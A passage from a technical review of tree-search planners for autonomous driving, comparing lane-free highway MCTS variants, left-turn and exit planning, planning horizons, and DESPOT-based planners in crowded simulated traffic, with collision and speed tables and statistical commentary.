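where v is its forward speed and v_d its desired speed. The reward is 1 at the desired speed, 0.5 at 1 metre per second away from it and 0.09 at 10 metres per second away. A vehicle held up far below its desired speed therefore gains almost nothing by recovering a single metre per second, while closing the last metre per second doubles the reward.

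A spacing term applies whether or not the rollout ends in a crash. It comes from Karalakou and colleagues, who trained a lane-free driver by trial and error and pointed out that a penalty for crashes alone arrives too late. At some speeds and distances, a collision becomes inevitable many steps before it happens. They therefore gave every pair of vehicles a danger score built from two elliptical fields of the form

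m / [ (|dx|/a)^p + (|dy|/b)^q + 1 ]^k.

Here dx and dy are the distances along and across the road, m is the danger at zero distance, and the other constants set the size and shape of the ellipse. One field depends only on distance, while the other stretches with the difference in speed, so its score rises sooner when one vehicle is quickly catching up with another. Peridis and colleagues sum these scores over all nearby vehicles and use the total as a negative reward.

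The total is a weighted sum, but the paper does not give the weights, so a reader can't calculate how much crash risk the planner would trade for speed. Incomplete reporting is not unusual in this field. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of reward functions for driving, could apply its eight sanity checks only where a paper gave enough information, and it found near-universal flaws.

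### A short look ahead

*Deep Learning-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, Peridis's (2024) diploma thesis on the same experiments, explains that the vehicle takes random actions in this planner's rollouts instead of following a driving rule. Each rollout lasts up to six steps, or 1.5 seconds, during which neighbouring vehicles keep their present forward and sideways speeds. The tree above the rollout rarely extends beyond three successive actions, even after many iterations, because fifteen branches at every node use up the iterations quickly. The planning horizon is therefore little more than two seconds, compared with eight for the planner of Tomov and colleagues.

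Looking two seconds ahead is enough here because all the traffic moves at similar speeds. A vehicle doing 35 metres per second behind one doing 25 can match its speed in two seconds by braking at 5 metres per second squared, and it needs only 10 metres of spare distance. Stopping for a stationary obstacle from 30 metres per second would take six seconds and 90 metres at the same braking rate, so the search would detect the obstacle far too late.

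The short horizon also limits the error from the constant-speed assumption. If a neighbour brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it is 2.5 metres behind its forecast position after one second and 10 metres behind after two. Replanning every quarter of a second corrects most of this error before it grows. The search predicts its own vehicle's motion without this error because it uses the same equations of motion as the simulator. In those equations, a vehicle can move sideways independently of its forward movement and always points straight down the road, so steering is easier than in a real car.

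### Collisions by number of iterations

Peridis and colleagues compare three versions of the search. Plain MCTS accounts only for vehicles in front. All-round MCTS also accounts for those behind, and guided MCTS adds a neural network to the all-round version. The table gives average collisions per simulated hour over five runs with different random seeds.

| Iterations | 5,400/h plain | 5,400/h all-round | 5,400/h guided | 9,400/h plain | 9,400/h all-round | 9,400/h guided | 12,000/h all-round | 12,000/h guided |
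|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 113.8 | 125.2 | 112.4 | 120.8 | 384.8 | 400.8 |
| 50 | 29.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 63.6 | 95.4 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 0 | 72.0 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 0 | 55.0 | 4.6 | 0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 500 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 48.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 25.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

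Plain MCTS has no column at 12,000 vehicles an hour because it could not complete those runs. The vehicles collided at the start of the road and traffic stopped moving.

The steepest improvement comes between 30 and 100 iterations, which the structure of the search helps to explain. Thirty iterations spread over fifteen actions give each action an average of two random rollouts, too few for a reliable estimate. The planner also does not extend a node until the search has visited it five times. If the visits were evenly spread, the fifteen possible next states would reach that threshold only after 75 iterations. Below that number, the vehicle is mostly choosing a single action based on two or three random continuations.

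Too little search is much more dangerous in denser traffic. With 30 iterations, all-round MCTS has about four times as many collisions at the highest flow as at the lowest, although there are only 2.2 times as many vehicles. By 500 iterations, the difference is no longer detectable in five runs.

In *TrafficFluid-Sim*, the simulator's manual, Troullinos, Chrysomallis and colleagues instruct users to switch off every consequence of a collision, so the program only reports it. The two vehicles pass through each other and drive on. On a real highway, a crash at 28 metres per second would block part of the road and might cause others, so the larger numbers in the table count separate contacts in traffic that wrecks never obstruct. The failure at 12,000 vehicles an hour is also harder to interpret, since wreckage can't have blocked the entrance. One possible cause is that the search ends a simulated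 future when a vehicle touches another, so two vehicles that already overlap can't plan how to separate.

### What a vehicle gains by looking behind

More search iterations do not make up for the missing information about vehicles behind. At the lowest flow, plain MCTS has 3.8 collisions an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.84, at both 500 and 1,000 iterations. Because the search uses random rollouts, this exact match suggests that the same few encounters end in a crash however long the search runs. At the middle flow, going up to 1,000 iterations still reduces collisions, but 25.8 an hour remain.

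An example shows why. A vehicle with a desired speed of 28 metres per second moves left to pass a slower one while another vehicle, travelling at 34, approaches in the space to its left. The overtaking vehicle's search doesn't simulate the faster vehicle, so moving left looks safe. The faster vehicle's search includes the overtaking vehicle but assumes that it will hold its course. By the time the next search detects the sideways movement, the faster vehicle may have too little room to brake. If both vehicles include each other in their searches, either can avoid the conflict.

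Peridis and colleagues credit the improvement to nudging. Because the spacing term covers vehicles behind as well as in front, a slow vehicle improves its score by moving aside when a faster one approaches. In conventional traffic it would have to change lanes, but here it only has to shift slightly to one side. *Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles in Lane-free Traffic* (2022), which uses a different planning method, also reports that reacting to vehicles behind seems to improve road capacity and flow stability.

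However, the comparison with plain MCTS combines the effect of courtesy, in which a vehicle makes room for another, with the effect of simply not driving into a vehicle that is already there. The simulator provides neighbours in front and behind through separate functions, so the plain search would presumably miss a vehicle alongside that is half a metre further back. No carmaker would build a planner that ignores its blind spot, and some of those 25.8 collisions may be ordinary sideswipes. An experiment in which vehicles avoid those behind but never make way for them would separate the two effects.

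Vehicles probably do move aside when nudged. When Karalakou and colleagues trained their single driver, they turned nudging off in all the surrounding vehicles. With nudging on, the others moved aside whenever the driver tried to overtake, so it would have learned to drive very aggressively. A planner that succeeds on a highway where every vehicle nudges may likewise depend on others giving way. Peridis and colleagues did not test their search among human drivers or vehicles that run different software.

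### Steering the search with a neural network

All-round MCTS still had collisions at 200 iterations. To reach a good decision sooner, Peridis and colleagues trained a network to predict which action a long search would choose, and used its predictions to guide a shorter search.

The training data came from all-round MCTS with 1,000 iterations per decision. The network receives 62 numbers, six for its own vehicle and seven for each of eight neighbours (four in front and four behind), and returns a probability for each of the fifteen actions. One of the seven numbers is the neighbour's desired speed, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planner had to infer from behaviour. On a real road, the other vehicles would have to transmit their desired speeds.

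The network's most probable action matched the long search's choice 72 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is expected, because random rollouts can lead the long search to different choices in the same situation. When Peridis removed this randomness by shortening the rollouts to a single step, a network trained on the new data reached 95.8 per cent. The original network was also well calibrated. Of the predictions it made with 70 to 80 per cent confidence, 77 per cent were correct. Calibration matters because the search uses the probabilities themselves, but it shows only that the network imitates the long search well. The network will also copy any mistakes that the long search tends to make.

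The probabilities enter the selection step through a formula called PUCT, in a variant taken from *Beyond Games*. The search now picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C_b √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) ) + C_p · P(s,a) / ( N(s,a) + 1 ).

The first two terms are the average result and the bonus for rarely tried actions, as in UCT. P(s,a) is the network's probability for action a in state s, and the constant C_p sets its weight. Suppose C_p is 1 and the network assigns 0.60 to moving gently left and 0.02 to braking hard. The network's term initially adds these amounts to the two actions' scores. For moving left, it falls to 0.20 after two tries of that action and 0.05 after eleven. The bonus for rarely tried actions shrinks much more slowly, with the square root of the number of tries. The network's predictions therefore guide the early iterations, and simulated results gradually matter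 more. A bad prediction wastes some iterations but does not permanently exclude the right action.

Guided MCTS had no collisions with 100 or more iterations at the lowest flow and with 200 or more at the other two. Peridis and colleagues report that it needed 400 fewer iterations than all-round MCTS to avoid collisions in light traffic and 300 fewer in dense traffic, but these numbers depend on the few iteration counts they tried. At the lowest flow, all-round MCTS first reached zero collisions between 201 and 500 iterations and guided MCTS between 51 and 100, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 100 to 450.

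At 30 and 50 iterations, guided MCTS had more collisions than all-round MCTS in all six comparisons, although only two of the differences are large relative to the variation between runs. Peridis and colleagues explain that the network learned from searches of 1,000 iterations, so it favours plans that succeed only if the search runs for enough iterations to work them out.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the network does better without search. At the lowest flow, there were 22 collisions an hour when each vehicle took the network's most probable action, against 113.8 when the same network guided a very short search of 30 iterations. The cause may be that the vehicle finally chooses the action with the highest average result, regardless of how many times it tried that action. Suppose the network directs twelve tries to a good action, which averages 0.6, and only one to a poor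 action, which happens to miss every other vehicle and returns 0.9. The vehicle then chooses the poor action. The network's guidance makes this error more likely because it leaves the other actions with fewer tries each. Choosing the action tried most often, the other common rule, might prevent it.

With enough iterations, the combination clearly beats the network alone, which had 35 collisions at the middle flow and 61 at the highest.

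### Speed

The average desired speed is 30 metres per second, so that is roughly the best average a planner could achieve. The table shows average speeds in metres per second with 1,000 iterations per decision.

| Version | 5,400/h | 9,400/h | 12,000/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS | 28.40 | 26.94 | – |
| All-round MCTS | 28.67 | 27.92 | 27.41 |
| Guided MCTS | 28.75 | 28.00 | 27.50 |
| Network alone | 28.42 | 27.61 | 26.98 |

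At the lowest flow the differences are tiny, with all-round MCTS saving about 0.17 seconds over plain MCTS on a 17-second trip. At the middle flow, plain MCTS is almost 1 metre per second slower and has far more collisions, so better information about the traffic improves both safety and speed. The average speed for plain MCTS at the highest flow is blank because vehicles jammed at the entrance instead of travelling the length of the road.

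Guided MCTS slows by only 4 per cent between the lowest and highest flows, although the number of vehicles on the road more than doubles. The short road may make all the planners look better than they would on a longer one, because vehicles all enter at 25 metres per second and leave before a queue has much time to form behind a slow one.

Cutting the search to 30 or 50 iterations slightly raises the average speed, and here safety and speed do conflict. Braking lowers the speed reward in nearly every rollout, but its benefit appears only in rollouts where the vehicle would otherwise have come close to another. With two or three tries per action, the search often misses those rollouts, so the vehicle doesn't brake. Peridis and colleagues call these decisions "reckless". The simulator also inflates the average speed because vehicles lose no time when they crash. If they had to stop, as real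 ones would, these short searches would probably produce the lowest average speeds instead of the highest.

### From collisions to a rate per kilometre

In one hour, 5,400 vehicles each drive half a kilometre, for a total of 2,700 vehicle-kilometres. Plain MCTS has 3.8 collisions over that distance, or one every 710 kilometres. At the middle flow it has 25.8 collisions an hour, or one every 180 kilometres. All-round MCTS with 30 iterations has one every 16 kilometres at the highest flow.

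For the versions without collisions, the data give only an upper limit on the collision rate. Five runs at the lowest flow cover 13,500 kilometres, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as one collision every 4,500 kilometres. The limits for the middle and highest flows, one every 7,800 and one every 10,000 kilometres, look better only because more vehicles drove. Pooling the three flows at 500 iterations gives 67,000 kilometres and a limit of one every 22,000 kilometres, but this uses a single rate for three quite different kinds of traffic. All these limits are somewhat too optimistic, because vehicles that share a road are not independent trials.

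To show, with the same confidence, a collision rate as low as the American rate of one reported crash every 850,000 kilometres, Peridis and colleagues would need about 940 collision-free hours at the lowest flow instead of five. This is feasible, since an hour of simulated traffic takes around 45 minutes to compute without the network and one computer could finish in a month. The results would still cover only identical, cooperative vehicles with perfect sensors on a straight road.

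### Iterations are not seconds

Guided MCTS needs fewer iterations but more computing time. Before each search, the network takes 44 milliseconds to evaluate 241 states, which are the current state and every state reachable in one or two actions. Simulating an hour therefore takes about three hours with guidance, compared with 45 minutes for all-round or plain search. In the same time, an unguided search could run roughly four times as many iterations, which would cancel most or all of the network's advantage. Peridis acknowledges that many quick iterations may be more efficient than fewer slow ones.

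Much of the delay arises because the search runs in C++ but has to call the network through Python. Evaluating one state takes 26 milliseconds and evaluating 241 takes only 44, so well over half the time goes on overhead that hardly depends on how much the network has to calculate. Peridis and colleagues expect a version written entirely in C++ to be much faster, but they have not built one. Their timings come from a desktop machine that simulates all the vehicles at once, so they don't show how quickly such a search would run on a car's own computer.

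## Left turns and highway exits: how long and how far to search

On a highway where all traffic moves in the same direction, a car can correct most bad decisions a moment later. It has much less room to change its plan when turning left across oncoming traffic or pulling out to pass just before an exit. In these cases, the search has to run long enough to find a narrow gap and look far enough ahead to include the end of the manoeuvre.

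### Iterations at a left turn

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Behavior Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2024) simulated an unprotected left turn and a highway exit, with five other vehicles on the road. In the left turn, where there is no green arrow and oncoming traffic does not have to stop, the self-driving car must first move into the left lane, then wait for a gap and accelerate through it. At the highway exit, the best plan is usually to speed up and overtake the car in front, which leaves more time to reach the ramp.

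| Iterations | Left turn: near-optimal | Left turn: collisions | Exit: near-optimal | Exit: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.00% | 17.33% | 95.33% | 0.33% |
| 2,000 | 54.00% | 10.67% | 96.67% | 0.33% |
| 2,500 | 57.00% | 7.00% | 96.67% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 64.33% | 4.33% | 96.67% | 0.33% |

Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 300, so each row probably comes from 300 runs. If so, 52, 32, 21 and 13 of the left-turn runs ended in a collision. The difference between 52 and 13 is far too large to be luck. The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain. If 2,500 and 3,000 iterations were equally safe, a difference as large as that between 21 and 13 would still appear in about one comparison in six.

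Collisions fall at every step in Wen and colleagues' table, although they describe the pattern as more complex than a steady decline. If the rates in the table were the true ones, about one in seven repeats of the experiment would still show a rise somewhere by chance. At the exit, each row has a single collision, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent, so the experiment can't show whether longer searches help there.

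At the left turn, both safety and efficiency improved as the search increased from 1,000 to 3,000 iterations. 39 fewer runs ended in a collision, and 37 more found near-optimal solutions. The share of runs in which the car avoided a crash but drove poorly stayed at about a third.

Wen and colleagues assume perfect sensing and prediction, so bad forecasts cannot have caused the 13 collisions that remain at 3,000 iterations. The search may still have been too short, its scoring may have penalized risk too lightly, or some runs may have begun in positions where a collision was unavoidable. A real car would also make forecasting errors and would have to decide quickly, while this planner needs up to a second.

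A more recent left-turn test has a stricter standard, under which a single collision in any run means failure. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that they treat as a black box, three times through each of 91 left-turn cases, with more cases chosen from the high-risk end. The system crashed in 7 of the 273 runs (2.56 per cent), although its behaviour before the paths crossed was "ultra-conservative" about two-thirds of the time. This rate isn't comparable with the 4.33 per cent above because the cases differ in difficulty, but Wen and colleagues' planner would also fail by this standard at every iteration count they tried.

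### When a longer search decides worse

Peridis and colleagues also found fewer collisions with more iterations in dense traffic. But more iterations do not guarantee steady improvement with UCT, even over enough runs to remove the noise. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) constructed two-player games in which UCT chooses the right move less often when it searches longer.

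Every position in these games is either won or lost, and a setting called the critical rate fixes how often a wrong move turns a win into a loss. When every wrong move did so, longer searches made worse decisions regardless of the other settings. When only half did, the effect almost disappeared. Longer searches did worse because they average results up the tree. Many moves later, a good first move and a bad one lead to nearly the same mixture of won and lost positions. If the search spreads its effort evenly over that deep tree, the two moves' averages at the root become almost equal.

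Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens, even with perfect evaluation of each position, if the exploration constant C is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for a search of N iterations. This threshold is about 41,000 for 3,000 iterations, which is too high for any sensible design, but in their experiments the decline often began at far lower values.

These games are only indirect evidence about driving, because oncoming drivers are not trying to cause a crash and braking can correct many wrong moves. A left turn does still contain some nearly fatal moves, such as stopping halfway across. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise users to plot decision quality against search effort before relying on UCT. Wen and colleagues' four rows make this comparison and show no decline up to 3,000 iterations.

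A more ordinary reason that a longer search can do harm is a wrong forecast. Suppose the planner predicts that an oncoming car will hold its speed, but it is accelerating. With a short, noisy search, the self-driving car might wait by chance, but a long search will reliably find the predicted gap and send the car into it.

### Weak actions and noisy values

Another problem arises when the planner does not know which of several situations it is in. Naghshvar, Sadek and Wiggers (2018), in *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty*, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, apply QMDP, the averaging method from the freeway study, with a separate tree search for each possible situation xᵢ, weighted by Wᵢ. The planner then takes the action with the highest value of

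Q̂(a) − α σ²(a), with Q̂(a) = Σ Wᵢ Q(xᵢ, a).

Here σ² is the variance of the action's value between situations, and α sets how strongly the planner avoids actions whose outcome is uncertain.

UCT is poorly suited to supplying these values because it is designed to find the best action in one tree and spends few iterations on the others. If two actions' true averages differ by 0.3 and C is 0.5, UCT tries the weaker action about 15 times in the first 1,000 iterations and about 19 times in 3,000, so hardly any of the extra 2,000 iterations improve the weaker action's estimate. This is harmless if the planner only needs to know which action is best in that tree.

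Estimation error becomes harmful once the planner averages action values across trees. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a stationary object lies at the edge of sensor range. In the tree where the road is clear, braking is a weak action, so its estimate may easily be wrong by 0.2. That tree has a weight of 0.9, so the error shifts the average for braking by 0.18. If values run from 0 to 1, the tree that contains the object can contribute at most 0.1 to the average, so the error from the clear-road tree can outweigh it.

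Naghshvar and colleagues change how the search selects actions at the root. With probability ε, it picks the action it has tried least, argmin N(s,a), and otherwise it follows the UCT formula. Below the root, it always uses UCT. When ε is 1, every first action gets an equal share of the iterations.

They tested the change in the obstacle scenario, using a car with a desired speed of 29 metres per second and a stationary object 400 metres ahead. Each decision used a 7.5-second planning horizon and 20,000 iterations, divided between a tree with the object and one without. These are the results for a sensor range of 60 metres.

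| α | ε | Average speed (m/s) | Safe distance at that speed (m) | Worst jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 16.5 | 40 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 40 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 29 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 19.2 | 53 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 18.9 | 52 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 23.2 | 76 | 3.6 |

With plain UCT, the car kept speeding up and slowing down. Equal exploration made it 16 per cent faster and cut the worst jerk almost by half. Speed doesn't change smoothly with ε, since the car was slowest of all with ε at 0.5, and one scenario is a narrow basis for choosing a setting. Naghshvar and colleagues also warn that equal exploration wastes computation when there are many actions; their planner had five. The car was fastest without the penalty for variance (last row), but at that speed it needs 76 metres to stop safely, and its sensors reach only 60.

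In the second test, the sensors at first underestimated the speed of a merging car. A planner that relied on the measurement accelerated to get ahead, detected the error late and reached the merge point with a time gap of 0.54 seconds. The risk-averse planner allowed for the car being faster than measured and kept a gap of 1.41 seconds, but drove 2 metres per second slower. This is a single example, with one draw of the sensor noise.

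In Wen and colleagues' left turns, the planner has a perfect forecast and only one situation to consider, so noisy averages cannot explain the collisions. On a real street, the oncoming driver may be about to turn or go straight. A planner that averages over these two possibilities with ordinary UCT will gain less from extra iterations than one would expect from their number.

### Passing a slow car before the exit

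A search cannot account for anything beyond its planning horizon, however many iterations it runs. Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2025) give two examples in *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving*. In both, the car is on a two-lane road with a 50 km/h limit, behind a vehicle doing 20 km/h. In one, the left lane ends ahead, and in the other, the car needs to take an exit.

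The earlier planner, COR-MP, looks a fixed five seconds ahead. In two scenarios, it moved left to pass a slow vehicle, then got stuck in a lane that was ending in the first and missed its exit in the second. The newer COR-MCTS uses COR-MP to score the states in a search tree, with a value between 0 and 1 for safety, comfort, obedience to traffic rules and other factors. It chooses among two lane changes, three ways of keeping the lane, and stopping. In both scenarios, it stayed behind the slow vehicle at 20 kilometres per hour.

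Five seconds is too short, as an example shows. Suppose the exit is 80 metres away, both cars are 5 metres long and the ego vehicle starts 10 metres behind the other car. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared up to the speed limit, it needs about 5.7 seconds and 62 metres to pass and open a 10-metre gap. That leaves 18 metres, or little more than a second, to move back and take the exit. A five-second plan ends before the pass is complete, so it includes the higher speed but not the missed exit.

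In a short test, the car that makes this mistake would score better on average speed. After ten seconds, the car that passed has averaged 44 kilometres per hour, while the one that waited has averaged 20 and has not yet reached the exit. Neither has crashed, so a collision count would not distinguish them. If missing the exit means a two-kilometre detour, the car that passed saves about 7 seconds on the way to the exit and then loses 144 seconds on the detour. A fair test has to continue until both cars reach their destination, or at least record whether they took the exit.

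Overtaking is sometimes better than staying behind, and in Wen and colleagues' exit experiment it was usually the best plan. The planner needs to judge whether there is enough road left to finish the pass. Essalmi and colleagues' two scenarios don't test this judgement, because a planner that never overtook would have done just as well. Essalmi and colleagues also give no collision rates or numbers of runs. A test at several distances from the exit would be more informative.

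*Intention-Guided Heuristic Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning for Off-Ramp Decision-Making* (2025), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, reports a 96.88 per cent success rate for taking exits among vehicles that replay recorded traffic. This figure matches 31 successes in 32 runs, though it also fits larger samples. If there were 32 runs, the true rate could be as low as 84 per cent.

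### The cost of looking further

COR-MCTS stops searching after one second or when its tree reaches 50 nodes. With six actions, two complete levels of the tree take 42 nodes, so the search can look far ahead only along a few branches. Its median running time was 196 milliseconds, compared with 52 for COR-MP. Sometimes the search got stuck in the tree and took much longer, and for a moving car these slowest decisions matter more than the median. Cutting away unpromising branches reduced the median to 114 milliseconds and eased the problem, at the risk of discarding the best plan. Essalmi and colleagues consider these times acceptable for choosing manoeuvres, which needs less frequent updates than steering and braking.

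The horizon's effect on driving is easier to measure with a planner that does not use tree search. In *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2024) ran 6,600 simulations of a car meeting a crossing pedestrian, with perfect predictions and 22 horizons from zero to 20 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a 1.6-second horizon was enough to avoid every collision. But the delay was longest with a 1.8-second horizon, when the pedestrian added 17.5 per cent to travel time. With an 8-second horizon, the pedestrian added 9.8 per cent.

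The likely reason is that a car that looks 1.6 seconds ahead has only 22 metres to react, and stopping in that distance means braking hard, at more than 4 metres per second squared. A car that looks 8 seconds ahead can slow down early and let the pedestrian cross without stopping. But a 20-second horizon took so much computing time that the planner fell from its intended 20 updates a second to fewer than 10, and the car's acceleration oscillated.

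Long horizons look better in tests with perfect predictions than they would with imperfect ones. *BITS* (2022), a system that drives simulated cars using learned predictions, performed about equally well with horizons of 10 and 20 steps, but failed significantly more often at 50 and 80. The short horizons made driving jerkier, with more frequent braking and acceleration.

A planner can avoid part of this conflict by treating the road and the traffic differently. The end of a lane is on the map, so it is as certain 20 seconds ahead as one second ahead, but forecasts of other drivers get less accurate the further ahead they look. *PALCAS* (2026), a lane-change adviser trained by trial and error, includes the distance to the exit in its reward. The reward favours the fastest lane while the exit is far away, and moving right as the exit gets closer. On one simulated route, its cars reached the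 exit lane about 400 metres early, while cars using the comparison systems stayed left too long and missed the exit. A tree search could score its final states in the same way, so that a plan ending in the wrong lane shortly before the exit would rank low even if the exit were beyond the search horizon.

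## Crowded city streets with many kinds of road user

A planner at a left turn may have only a handful of oncoming cars to predict, but at Meskel Square in Addis Ababa, trucks, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians enter a large intersection from several directions and compete for space. Panpan Cai, Yuanfu Luo, David Hsu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore developed planners for such crowds and a simulator to test them. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2022, and Cai has since helped to build a much faster planner. The older experiments are still useful because they report both safety and driving speed.

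### How intentions multiply

These planners track the 20 nearest road users. Each may take one of several routes, and the car has to infer which one from how the road user moves. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) also distinguishes attentive road users, who try to avoid others, from distracted ones, who don't. With three possible routes, each road user has six possible combinations of route and attentiveness.

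| Road users | Combinations of routes | Combinations of routes and attention | Probabilities to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 | 30 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 60 million | 60 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.7 million billion | 120 |

The belief stays small because the planner treats road users as independent and stores separate probabilities for each. Combinations of their behaviour matter once the search simulates the traffic, because the car's action has to suit what everybody does at the same time. There are too many combinations to simulate in a third of a second, but most differ only in details that don't affect the car, such as which way a cyclist 40 metres behind will turn.

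### A fixed set of futures

DESPOT, the algorithm that beat POMCPOW on the freeway task, samples a fixed set of scenarios before it starts to search (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016, *DESPOT*). Each scenario consists of a starting state, drawn from the planner's belief, and a list of random numbers. The starting state includes a route for every road user, and the random numbers determine every later chance event. A scenario therefore has exactly one outcome for any given sequence of the car's actions.

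DESPOT's tree contains every action, but only the observations that occur in the K sampled scenarios. With |A| actions, |Z| observations and D levels, a full tree has on the order of |A|ᴰ|Z|ᴰ nodes, while DESPOT's has on the order of |A|ᴰK. For three actions, ten observations and five levels, a full tree has about 24 million nodes, while DESPOT's has about 120,000 with 500 scenarios. Ye and colleagues found 500 scenarios sufficient for some large problems.

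DESPOT tests every action in the same K futures, whereas UCT draws a new random future in each iteration. UCT might try braking in a future where a motorcyclist stays in lane and keeping speed in one where the motorcyclist cuts across, and it needs many iterations to average out these differences. The two methods also choose branches differently. DESPOT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node, while UCT uses an average result plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. DESPOT follows the action with the highest upper bound, and then the observation with the most remaining uncertainty, measured by the gap between the bounds. It bases a node's value on the best action, whereas UCT's average includes the bad actions it tried.

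A plan may suit a fixed sample of K scenarios only by chance. This is more likely for an elaborate plan, with a different response to every observation, than for a simple one. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the plan.

The number of scenarios needed depends on how unlikely the dangerous event is. If a motorcyclist has a 1 per cent chance of cutting across the car's path, a sample of 64 scenarios misses this 53 per cent of the time and a sample of 500 less than 1 per cent of the time, however many other road users there are. But twenty road users can form 1,140 different groups of three, and if a danger arises only when all three people in one group independently do something with a probability of 10 per cent, even 500 scenarios miss it 61 per cent of the time.

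### LeTS-Drive among pedestrians

*LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019) simulated a car among pedestrians on 12 maps, each 40 metres square, with roads 8 to 16 metres wide. Three times a second, the car jointly chose an angle for its front wheels, in steps of 5 degrees, and whether to accelerate, brake or hold its speed. If the wheels turn up to 30 degrees either way, the car has 39 possible actions each time, and four levels of the search tree contain 2.3 million action sequences.

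Two neural networks shorten the search. The policy network estimates which actions an expert planner would choose, and the search favours those, much as in the lane-free experiments. The value network estimates the total future reward from a given state, so the search can stop early and use this estimate instead of exploring the branches below. Stopping after two levels instead of four would leave 1,521 possible sequences.

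Both networks learned from drives by a simpler planner, which first plans a path and then searches only for the best acceleration along it. This planner and the unguided search over steering and speed both use the algorithm from *HyP-DESPOT* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2018), which runs DESPOT in parallel on a computer's main and graphics processors. The last baseline, local avoidance, picks a safe velocity only for the next moment. Each planner made about 1,000 drives, with two minutes to reach the goal in each.

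| Planner | Drives with a collision | Reached the goal | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local avoidance | 17.1% | 57.3% | 37.2 |
| Search over steering and speed | 1.6% | 77.4% | 33.5 |
| Search over speed only | 0.5% | 99.8% | 43.2 |
| Policy network alone | 1.2% | 94.6% | 43.5 |
| LeTS-Drive | 0.2% | 99.8% | 29.6 |

LeTS-Drive reached the goal almost a third sooner than the planner it learned from. The evidence that it is also safer is much weaker, because the collision rates correspond to about two collisions for LeTS-Drive and five for the other planner. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur 45 per cent of the time.

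The travel times cover only successful drives, which makes the unguided search over steering and speed look faster than it is. Its successful drives took ten seconds less than those of the speed-only search, but at least 21 per cent of its drives ended neither at the goal nor in a collision. If every failed drive counts as two minutes, it averages 53 seconds and the speed-only search averages 43.

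On one of three new maps, the policy network alone had no collisions, while LeTS-Drive collided in 0.07 per cent of drives. But the network reached the goal in only 94 per cent of drives, compared with 99 per cent for LeTS-Drive, and a car that gets stuck has fewer chances to collide.

All the planners that use search predict pedestrians' movements with PORCA, the same model that moves the pedestrians in the simulator. The planners would lose this advantage on a real street.

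### Collisions per step and per kilometre

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, introduced a simulator that builds mixed traffic on real street maps. They tested planners at Meskel Square, on a highway in Singapore and at the Magic Roundabout in Swindon, England, each with 120 road users. A motion model called GAMMA moves the crowd. From the velocities that each road user can follow without hitting its neighbours, GAMMA picks the one closest to that road user's preferred velocity. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *SUMMIT*, explain that two road users on a collision course share responsibility for avoiding the collision.

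Their planner, Context-POMDP, uses HyP-DESPOT to choose among three accelerations for a car with a top speed of 6 metres per second. One baseline lets GAMMA drive the car. The other, a roll-out planner, simulates taking each possible next action and then following a simple rule that slows the car when someone is close ahead. Cai and colleagues report collisions per step of a third of a second, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates.

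| Planner | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Average speed (m/s) | Collisions per hour | Collisions per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-out | 0.95 | 2.10 | 10 | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 2 | 5.53 | 22 | 1.1 |
| Context-POMDP | 0.69 | 4.53 | 7 | 0.5 |

The roll-out planner has less than half as many collisions as GAMMA per unit of time, but slightly more per unit of distance. GAMMA's rate by distance has only one significant figure, so the two may be about equal on that measure. The roll-out planner looks safer by time only because, as Cai and colleagues note, it can barely move in the crowd.

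Context-POMDP does better than both by either measure. It still had a collision every 2.2 kilometres, though Cai and colleagues call its driving safe. The simulated crowd is deliberately aggressive, so this rate doesn't carry over to ordinary streets, but a car that collided this often could not go on a public road.

### Learning from the improved planner

The networks in LeTS-Drive learned from a fixed set of drives by a weaker planner, so they could not learn from the better driving they made possible. Cai and Hsu instead trained the networks repeatedly on the guided planner's own drives in SUMMIT, using the improved networks to guide the next drives. In one version, the policy network copies the planner's choices. In another, it learns from the rewards the car actually receives, so errors in the planner's traffic model affect it less. Training took about 20 hours in simulated traffic at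 Meskel Square with 110 road users.

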